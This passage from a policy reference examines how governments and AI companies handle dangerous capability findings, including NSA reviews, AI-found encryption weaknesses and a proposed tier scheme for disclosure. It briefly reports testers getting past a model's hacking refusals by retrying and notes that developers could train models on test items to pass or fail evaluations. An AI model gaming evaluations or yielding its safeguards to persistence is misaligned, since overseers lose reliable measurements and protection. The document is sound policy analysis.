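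It is less clear what happens after a worrying result. The release mentions sharing information and encouraging voluntary product improvements, but it gives no thresholds, deadlines or rules about who may learn of a result. It also does not report what the 40 evaluations found. CAISI has been more open about a foreign model. It concluded that China's DeepSeek fell short on accuracy, security and cost, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

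CAISI's findings sometimes become public once they are harmless. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. A dangerous ability is harder to deal with than a product flaw, because a company can restrict its own model but can't stop a competitor's model from acquiring the same ability.

The software industry welcomed the May agreements. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work. Four weeks later, President Trump gave the central role in a new review process to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect US government communications.

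### The June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting other officials. The order does not mention CAISI.

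The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners; and
3. help the government to choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

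Suppose a company notices that an unfinished model has become unusually good at finding flaws in software. It can ask for a decision without waiting until the model is ready to sell. If the model exceeds the threshold, officials can study it first, and then perhaps a power company or a bank can use it to find and fix its own weak points before the public gets access.

The order makes no further provision for models below the threshold, even those that just miss it, so it does not grade precursory capabilities in the way Pistillo and Stix proposed. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a finding that a model had become better at biology or at hiding its goals from its developers.

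The order deals with software vulnerabilities separately. It created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can check vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. This suits a bug in a particular program, which its maker can fix.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, pointed out that classifying the threshold lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public or consulting anyone. The firm also wondered whether officials would use early access to extract concessions from developers. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence for releasing a model, but this wording does not rule out informal pressure.

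### A framework that is unclassified but undisclosed

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The tests and thresholds were classified, and the White House also kept the unclassified framework from the public.

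There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail them, and a list of the hacking problems that worry the NSA would help hackers. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as how a company asks for a decision or how long it waits for an answer. The Department of Energy keeps its nuclear classification guides secret but publishes its rules for making and reviewing classification decisions.

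OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework. Developers of open-source models mostly got no preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), which also describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the framework published. Some of those developers may not have needed a preview, since *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) had reported in August that the plan would exempt them. But they could not read the exemption to check whether it covered their own models.

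*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued. Within two weeks the government had released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. The pages showed little more than that the White House's science director and its chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

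Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that secret criteria known to only a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that more openness could prevent. She expected the two sides to agree on a schedule for further releases. They reached an agreement in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

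On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a further set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The reviews may be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. In the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He describes the arrangement as "like a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or give the reasons, so readers cannot tell whether officials acted on a dangerous capability that a model already had or on an early sign of one.

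### What companies publish about their own models

Companies publish many capability results in system cards, and how much they reveal depends on the subject. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only basic internet access. Anthropic published the scores but not the plans. It published no results for nuclear and radiological weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration ran those tests, and Anthropic wrote only that they helped it design safeguards.

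A reader of that card could learn that the model had moved closer to a red line in biology, but not how much progress it had made in nuclear matters. This difference comes from the old restrictions on nuclear information, not from how near the model was to either danger.

California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, lets a developer redact its safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The largest developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, which the public has no right to read. These summaries are a modest form of early reporting, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing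 it.

### The encryption findings

In late 2026 the government and the companies had to handle an incomplete and alarming result. Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that no computer can solve in a useful amount of time. If somebody finds a good enough shortcut for one of these problems, every system that relies on that problem becomes weaker at once.

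Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that bears on encryption. These private conversations had begun by the summer, according to VandeHei. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

That belief was a forecast, much like Union Carbide's 1960 estimate of how soon other countries could build centrifuge plants. The NSA asked the companies to pause the work, as the Atomic Energy Commission had asked private centrifuge companies to stop theirs. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the partial results and complete the work.

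Accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had agreed to it. Sources told Reuters that all three had, in a report The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One source said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google's research had nearly stopped in November.

The public learned about all this in pieces over one week:

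- **Monday 30 November:** The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on possible breakthroughs in cryptography. On the same day, Anthropic published a separate result about newer encryption standards.
- **Wednesday 2 December:** The NSA called for a faster change to new encryption and revealed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting systems in use. Eight technology companies supported the call.
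- **Thursday 3 December:** The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **Saturday 5 December:** OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about their findings.
- **Sunday 6 December:** Axios and Reuters described the private warnings, the pause at Google and the rules that the NSA was considering.

NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems to list the encryption they depend on, assess the risk and start replacing whatever is vulnerable with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The agency did not identify the companies or the affected algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). On the same day, the NSA and two other federal offices stated that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Paoletto,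 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Many people struggled to reconcile the two messages. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), by Saturday a US official was assuring reporters that "people don't need to hoard food".

According to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when".

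The two companies said in their statement that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not name the affected systems. They did not mention a pause, but they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

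This resembles the tearline that Pistillo and Stix suggested for reports between governments, but it was released to the whole world, and its main content was a recommendation to upgrade.

### The rules the NSA is considering

The pause was a response to one set of findings. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the NSA has also drafted more lasting rules and shown them to AI companies. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive work on cryptography, and the NSA would be the first to review any significant finding in AI code-breaking. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

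Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government often requires private employees who do sensitive work for it to hold security clearances, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. If the government went ahead, these would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s, when it tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption and eventually gave up.

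The three proposals would act at different points. A clearance rule controls who may do the research, so it would apply before there was a result to grade. A first look would apply once a researcher had found something, and would depend heavily on what counts as "significant". An isolated lemma might look insignificant to the person who proved it but very important to a code-breaker who knew what else was needed. To explain why the lemma mattered, the NSA would have to reveal some of what it knows.

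Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". He also called encryption a "special case", so his remarks do not endorse similar rules for other capabilities.

### Two findings that Anthropic published

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery almost the opposite way. On 28 July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate to become a US post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers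 withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

Nobody was using HAWK to protect real messages, so publication put no one in danger. It also prevented a later problem, because a weak scheme could have become a standard and ended up in millions of devices. Candidates go through public review so that outsiders will attack them.

The result Anthropic published on 30 November was a harder case because it concerned the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards that organisations are already adopting. Publishing it let independent cryptographers check the method, and the standards survived. Sabin reported that the cryptographers found the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

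| Finding | Was the system in use? | What the company disclosed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July 2026 | No, it was a candidate standard | The attack | The designers withdrew HAWK the next day |
| Post-quantum standards, November 2026 | Yes, organisations had begun adopting them | The method | Outside experts judged it impractical |
| Weaknesses reported privately, 2026 | Yes, widely | That weaknesses exist and which standards are safe | A pause, and a public call to upgrade |

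All three findings came from AI models working on closely related subjects, probably with similar skill. They were treated differently mostly because their targets differed. A weakness in an unused system can be fixed by abandoning the system, an impractical attack needs no urgent fix, and a weakness in a widely used system may take years to repair. A grading scheme based only on the model's ability would not have reflected these differences.

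### The NSA's earlier attempt at review

The NSA had tried to get an early look at cryptographic research once before. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful new encryption methods, in a field previously left largely to intelligence agencies. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its members might break export law by publishing such work. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. After protests, it lifted the order within a few months.

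Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then argued in public that open research could damage national security, and asked for talks. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors let the NSA see their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes and would explain its reasons as far as it could, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements. Submitting a paper and following the NSA's advice were both voluntary. Davida, a member of the group, opposed even voluntary review.

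Some researchers submitted their papers, while others never took part. Academic cryptography still grew into a large international field. The system's limits were obvious by 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Xerox researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online.

Voluntary control should be easier in 2026 in one respect. Under the 1981 system, the NSA needed the cooperation of hundreds of academics, who gained little from submitting their work and could lose credit for a discovery if a review delayed publication. It now needs the cooperation of a few large companies that already have close dealings with the government and control the most capable models. The pauses reported by Reuters suggest that these companies will also give up more than the academics did, since the academics were asked only to submit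 their papers and could continue their research.

The disadvantage is that everyone outside the arrangement can still do the same research. Developers abroad have no reason to wait for the NSA, and anyone can run an open-weight model without asking its maker. A pause at three companies therefore helps only while they are well ahead.

The history of cryptography is also a reason to be cautious about stricter control. Much of the encryption that now protects the internet grew out of the research that worried the NSA in the 1970s. A compulsory system might have kept some foreign governments from learning to protect their secrets, but it could also have left ordinary people with weaker encryption.

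### Does secrecy delay the repair?

Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, thinks the government handled the findings badly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he complains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, published only one short statement, which named no algorithms. In it, the agency expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up their plans. Soghoian understands that people who know more have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke.

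Others offered partial information instead. The head of one internet company, which had received a briefing, told people which kinds of encryption they should assume were affected. A well-known security expert repeated a tip from a source he trusted. The maintainer of a widely used cryptography library tried to infer the target from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out. Some of this may be right, but readers cannot tell which parts.

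Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could knock important systems offline. He wants independent cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to discuss them. He also distrusts the NSA as the government's voice on this subject, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Seeing every new weakness first would help the agency warn the public, but would also give it a chance to use the weakness first. He believes the government's internal process for choosing between those aims leans towards secrecy.

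Other critics object to restricting the research at all. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts argue that controls would harm national security. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the view that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for a similar point, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The two companies included this argument even though they had reportedly paused their research at the NSA's request.

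Both companies found weaknesses separately, which supports the critics. They may not have found the same ones, but two successes within months suggest that other capable developers could find similar weaknesses.

The NSA has not answered these critics in detail, and it did not respond to Reuters. Its case has to be pieced together from its announcement and officials' comments to reporters. A partial attack on encryption is unusually dangerous to publish because a hostile government could complete it in secret and read other people's messages without their knowledge. Keeping the work at a few companies also gives thieves fewer targets. VandeHei writes that no other federal agency has the expertise and staff to test the strongest models and deal with a sudden encryption crisis.

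The agency can also reasonably argue that secrecy does not have to prevent repair, because people can upgrade to post-quantum encryption without knowing how the attack on the old encryption works. The new standards already exist and rest on different mathematics, so the NSA could tell everyone to switch without explaining why. It could not have done this if the weakness had been in the only good method available.

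Withholding the names of the affected systems is harder to defend. A hospital or city with thousands of old devices cannot replace them all at once, and the names would help it decide which to replace first. Naming a system would point attackers towards it, but they can already read public guesses about which systems are affected.

The delay before the warning probably did more harm than the missing details. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. If an attack becomes practical in 2029, an upgrade in 2028 will protect new messages but not those recorded in 2026. The companies and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer, but the public call to hurry came in December. A pause in research gives defenders time, but most of them did not know during those months that they needed it.

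## Assigning a sensitivity tier to a capability result

When AI companies and US officials finally spoke about the encryption weaknesses, they published a warning but withheld the method. There is little reason to protect both equally and for the same length of time, because a warning mostly helps defenders, while a method can directly help an attacker.

A capability result can instead have a separate tier for each of its parts. The scheme set out here is this reference's own illustration, and no government or company uses it. It has three tiers:

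- Open information can go to anyone.
- Controlled information can go to people who need it for their work and have agreed to protect it, such as CAISI's evaluators, safety staff at other developers and the people who defend the systems at risk. They do not need a security clearance.
- Classified information can go only to people who have both a clearance and a need to know.

The controlled tier sits below Confidential, the lowest American classification level. Other governments already have a grade there. Pistillo and Stix list the European Union's "Restricted" level, for information whose disclosure could disadvantage the Union or its members, and the British marking "Official-Sensitive". In 2024 they believed the British AI institute was probably using the latter for information it received from developers.

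Other tier schemes for AI grade systems rather than findings about them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let anyone download or anonymously use models with deliberately limited abilities, but offer frontier models only to vetted organisations. A finding about a frontier model needs its own grade, because the news that a dangerous model can do something may be harmless.

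### The parts of a result and their starting tiers

Suppose a developer's red line is a model that can disable a power company's network without human help. The developer builds 40 simulated networks and tests an unreleased model on them. When its first way into a network fails, the model finds another in only 2 of the 40. After engineers change how they combine prompts and tools, the model finds another in 12. This result has six parts.

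| Part | In this example | Starting tier | When to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | The model can recover from a failed attempt | Open | Controlled if it points to a real weakness that nobody has repaired |
| Score | 12 out of 40 | Open as a total, controlled in detail | Open in detail if the breakdown would not help an attacker choose a target |
| Test items | The 40 simulated networks | Controlled | Open once testers stop using them |
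| Method | The new way of combining prompts and tools | Controlled | Classified if it removes a critical difficulty |
| Outputs | Records of what the model did in each network | Controlled | Open if harmless, classified if usable against a real system |
| Weights | The model itself | Controlled | Open if anyone can already download an equally capable model |

These starting tiers are based on the nuclear presumptions, under which general descriptions of a production process are open and the details of its critical steps are secret. An official would ask whether each part of a capability result shows readers that something is possible or helps them do it.

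The bare fact that a model has a capability usually only encourages rivals. Ball and Kokotajlo, whom Pistillo and Stix cite, wanted developers to disclose capabilities still in development, but only by confirming when a model had achieved them. Such a confirmation can still be a secret in its own right, however short it is. An attacker who learns that "component K determines whether the plant runs well", or that "this model can break that cipher", knows where to look.

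Scores are easier to publish when the sensitive details are left out. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for unnamed leading US models. Readers could see how far behind the Chinese model was without learning which US model was the most dangerous. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly publishes an overall grade for each system but withholds its results in particular categories.

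Test items need protection even if they contain nothing dangerous, because developers could train models on them. Such training may already distort results on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares models that anyone can download with the best private models on 17 benchmarks. The downloadable models were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Training on the public questions could explain the difference, though the private tests may also measure different skills.

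The method is usually the part of a capability result that would most help a competitor or attacker. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as a shared interest among rivals, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". If a new combination of prompts and tools also works on models other than the one it was first tried on, anyone who learns it can apply it to a downloadable model.

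A developer can divide a result this way among its own staff. According to Pistillo and Stix, under Anthropic's 2024 policy ordinary staff would see a summary of a report on a model's capabilities, with the most sensitive material removed, and a smaller group would see a nearly complete version.

Outputs vary too much for any starting tier to be reliable. Most of the records in the example would show a model failing to get into an imaginary network, but one might contain an attack that also works on real equipment. Outputs therefore start as controlled, because somebody has to read them before release.

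Weights differ from the other parts because anyone who has them has the capability itself, and can produce new outputs at will and remove the safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, sometimes refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Even so, classifying the weights of a commercial model would be impractical, since every engineer who worked on it would need a clearance. Strict physical and computer security would protect the weights better than a label.

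### Nearness to a red line and harm from disclosure

Pistillo and Stix would protect a result more strictly the closer the capability is to a red line. That is a reasonable first guess, because an attacker can more easily use a nearly complete capability. But they also describe how British officials choose a level of security by considering what would happen if the information got out and how able and motivated an adversary is to obtain it, neither of which measures how close a capability is to a red line.

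The two measures often give different results. OpenAI's announcement that it was treating GPT-5 as "High" for biological and chemical risks was about as near to a red line as a public result can be, but it did not help anyone make a weapon. By contrast, publishing a method that lets models keep working on a difficult task for weeks could advance many dangerous capabilities at once, even though the skill is general, early and far from most red lines.

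A scheme based only on how close a capability is to the line would restrict the OpenAI statement and release the method. It would also give the bare fact, the score and the method of a single result the same grade, since all three concern the same capability.

If a danger is near, that is a good reason to tell people about the result quickly, since they have less time to prepare. But the harm that disclosure could cause is a better guide to how much of the result they should receive.

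### A worked example

Disclosing a method can do more harm at one time than at another. Suppose a hostile group wants to disable a power company's network using whatever AI models it can obtain. It must get in, recover when its first approach fails, and cause lasting damage. Its chances of doing these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively (all numbers here are invented).

If the group must complete all three steps, and success at one does not affect its chances at the others, its chance of completing the attack is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the developer publishes its method and this raises the group's chance of success at the recovery step from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of completing the attack rises to 0.15, so disclosure adds 0.05.

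Better downloadable models later raise the chances of getting in and of causing damage to 0.9 each. The developer still has not published its method, and nobody else has found it.

| | Getting in | Recovering | Causing damage | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, method secret | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Now, method published | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Later, method secret | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.324 |
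| Later, method published | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.486 |

Publishing the method later would add 0.162, more than three times as much as publishing it now. Among 100 such groups, that is about 16 extra successful attacks instead of five. The method is the same in both cases, and so is the list of steps that a group has to complete. Its sensitivity has changed because the other two steps have become easier:

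added chance = chance of getting in × chance of causing damage × rise in the chance of recovering

Published software fixes have become more useful to attackers, even though they are no more detailed than before. An attacker can study a fix to learn what was wrong with the program, then attack users who have not yet received the update. This used to take considerable skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, had turned published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

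The example also shows that "significantly" is ambiguous in legal tests based on whether disclosure would make harm "significantly" more likely, such as the adverse-effect test for controlled nuclear information. It could refer to the proportional increase or the absolute one. Publishing the method multiplies the chance of a successful attack by 1.5 both now and later, but the number of extra attacks triples. An official who looked only at the proportion would miss that change. The added chance of an attack, together with how much harm each attack would do, is the better measure for deciding on a tier.

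Suppose officials control a method if publishing it would add at least 0.02 to the chance of this attack, and classify it if publishing it would add at least 0.10. The method starts as controlled and later becomes classified, but this depends on the two assumptions about the steps.

The steps may not be independent. A group skilled enough to get in may also be skilled enough to cause lasting damage. In the extreme case, the half of all groups that can get in are the same half that can cause lasting damage, so the chance of doing both is 0.5 rather than 0.25. Publishing the method would then add 0.10 from the start, and officials would classify it at once.

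The method's step is also not always necessary. Suppose a group can also recover by bribing an employee, which works half the time. In the later situation, its chance of recovering by either route is 0.7 without the method and 0.8 with it. The chance of a successful attack is 0.567 if the method stays secret and 0.648 if it is published. Publication now adds only 0.081, so the method stays in the controlled tier. The possibility of bribery makes the network less safe, but it also makes the secret less valuable. Money spent on protecting the method might do more good if the power company used it to watch for bribery.

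Nobody can estimate real chances precisely enough to rely on cut-offs like these. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it shows that an official assessing a result should ask which other steps an attacker would still have to complete, how hard those steps are now, and whether there is a way around the step in question.

### Review and expiry

A tier for an AI result should usually last for months, because other developers catch up quickly. Open-weight models are the best evidence of this. Once such a model has a skill, withholding news of that skill from the public achieves very little.

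Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months for January to May 2026.

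The gap in hacking ability seems to be larger. UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two estimates come from different tests, so the October figure does not necessarily mean that the gap widened.

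The gap also depends on the task. On short tests of separate hacking skills, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about four months behind. It was nearly seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack that UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. But if the difference is real, separate skills spread sooner than the ability to combine them, and a secret about one remaining step may become more valuable for a while.

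These estimates start from the public release of a closed model. As Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company discovers a skill three months before release, and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, defenders have nine months from the discovery to prepare. If the company tells them only at release, they lose three of those months.

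Releasing a method along with the rest of a result once the usual gap has passed could be a serious mistake. In the worked example, publishing the method would at first add 0.05 to the chance of an attack. Suppose that after six months open-weight models have made the other two steps easy but still recover only 40% of the time. Publication would now add 0.162. After nine months they recover 60% of the time by themselves and the method no longer helps them, so publication would add nothing. An expiry date at six months would therefore release the method when it was most dangerous.

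A calendar works better for the bare fact and the score, which do less harm and which other people most need. The rules could be as follows:

| Part | Review | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fact and score, if withheld | After 90 days | On the model's public release, or after 90 days unless a named official renews the restriction |
| Test items | Every six months | When testers stop using them and someone has repaired any real flaws they contain |
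| Method | Every three months | When it is already public, or downloadable models do as well without it |
| Outputs | Every three months | When they no longer work against systems that people use |
| Weights | Before any release | When downloadable models already match the model's dangerous abilities |

The three-month intervals come from the shortest current estimates of the gap. Defenders should plan for the shortest one because preparing too early does them less harm than preparing too late. An official who is about to release a method should test whether the available models can already do without the method, rather than rely on an average. UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

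Some events should bring a review forward. The most important is progress on another step towards the same red line, since this can raise the tier as well as lower it. A leak, an independent discovery or a repair to the affected system should also prompt a review. For a repair, the relevant date is when users install it. The Firefox fixes were dangerous because they were public before users had them.

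Somebody must also be accountable for each restriction. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for research papers that would suit capability results. A committee that includes an independent reviewer completes a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how likely the harm is and how large it would be
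3. whether removing some details or limiting access would be enough
4. how much the researchers will disclose
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. When it does approve one, it publishes a log entry with the kind of material withheld, the review date and the names of the people who signed. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half the members of the committee that hears the challenge must be new.

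This is much stricter with the people who impose secrecy than nuclear law is, since Restricted Data has no expiry date. Its drawback for capability results is that a log listing every restricted method would show rivals which subjects were producing discoveries. A government might therefore have to publish the entries in batches or describe the subjects broadly.

New results also need a default while the committee decides. The safest default is to treat everything except the bare fact and the total score as controlled for 30 days. If the committee cannot decide by then, it should say so publicly and extend the hold once. Nuclear rules resolve significant doubt in favour of openness, and the same rule could apply here after the extension. This would sometimes release harmful results, but without it a busy committee could keep results secret by not discussing them.

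### Is AI too different from nuclear technology?

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have become common in government, policy debates and the press. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks they often mislead. A nuclear weapon does harm directly, whereas a released AI model does harm later, when some of its users use it maliciously. Gibbons quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

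This objection is correct and changes the scheme. Once a company lets the public use a model, customers can discover its skills, so the bare fact and the score should become open. A company that kept them secret while selling the model would mostly be hiding them from people who wanted to protect themselves. Keeping results secret also cannot make up for a bad decision to release a model.

Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect, since the US President alone can order a nuclear launch and the head of an AI company can similarly make a decision that eventually affects millions of people. A tier scheme could easily concentrate power in the same way, because a single official or chief executive who chose the tiers could hide a result that was embarrassing. The independent reviewer and the right to challenge a restriction are meant to prevent this.

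AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, gives three further differences. AI is useful in almost every part of the economy, while nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly as a weapon. AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that governments can lock away. Its strategic value grows gradually with its performance, whereas even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position.

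AI's generality is a strong argument against a category like Restricted Data, which covers a whole subject from the start. It is a weaker argument against assigning tiers to parts of a result, because most of what researchers learn about AI would never enter a restricted tier. Methods with many good uses are harder to grade. The combination of prompts and tools in the example might also help a model recover from errors in ordinary programming, in which case controlling it would hurt thousands of companies. Nuclear officials usually leave such knowledge open if it has many peaceful users, and AI officials would probably have to do the same, even though some attackers would benefit.

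A more serious problem is that AI has no ingredient as scarce as nuclear material, which governments can still restrict after knowledge of weapon design has spread. The nearest equivalent is advanced chips. According to the commentary, a few companies dominate chip production, but chips are smuggled on a large scale and software can get more out of each one. Secrecy about AI therefore has less support from other controls than nuclear secrecy does, so an official should be less willing to assume that an attacker who has the method will still fail at a later step.

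A tier scheme can still work when capabilities improve gradually. Any red line will be partly arbitrary, but speed limits are too, and they are useful. If anything, gradual improvement suits several tiers better than a simple choice between secret and public.

*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) favors building on ordinary standards bodies, such as those for medicines and aviation, over nuclear institutions. Such bodies could set rules for testing models and using them safely, but they would still have to decide how much of a worrying test result to publish. The paper also argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. A tier scheme could start at that level, with one country and a handful of developers.

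### Does knowledge spread too quickly for tiers to help?

If open-weight models catch up within months, secrecy cannot keep a capability out of reach for long. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. UK AISI calculated that one long run of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts the same reasoning for export controls, which give a country some time before competitors catch up and whose value depends on how the country uses that time.

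Some defenders cannot do much in six months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open models, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. An early warning would help the hospital more than a few extra months of secrecy about the method. The hospital gets both if the method stays controlled and the fact that the capability exists is published at once, although neither would replace its old equipment.

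Short-lived secrecy also holds researchers back much less, provided the restriction really ends. A nuclear scientist who entered the field in 1950 could expect some of its facts to stay secret for a whole career, whereas a researcher under a short restriction might wait nine months for a method.

### Does secrecy hinder safety research and defence?

Safety research already lacks outside checks. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to refute its central claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but such citations cannot be common. If developers withheld more methods and test items, even fewer people could check whether a reported capability was real.

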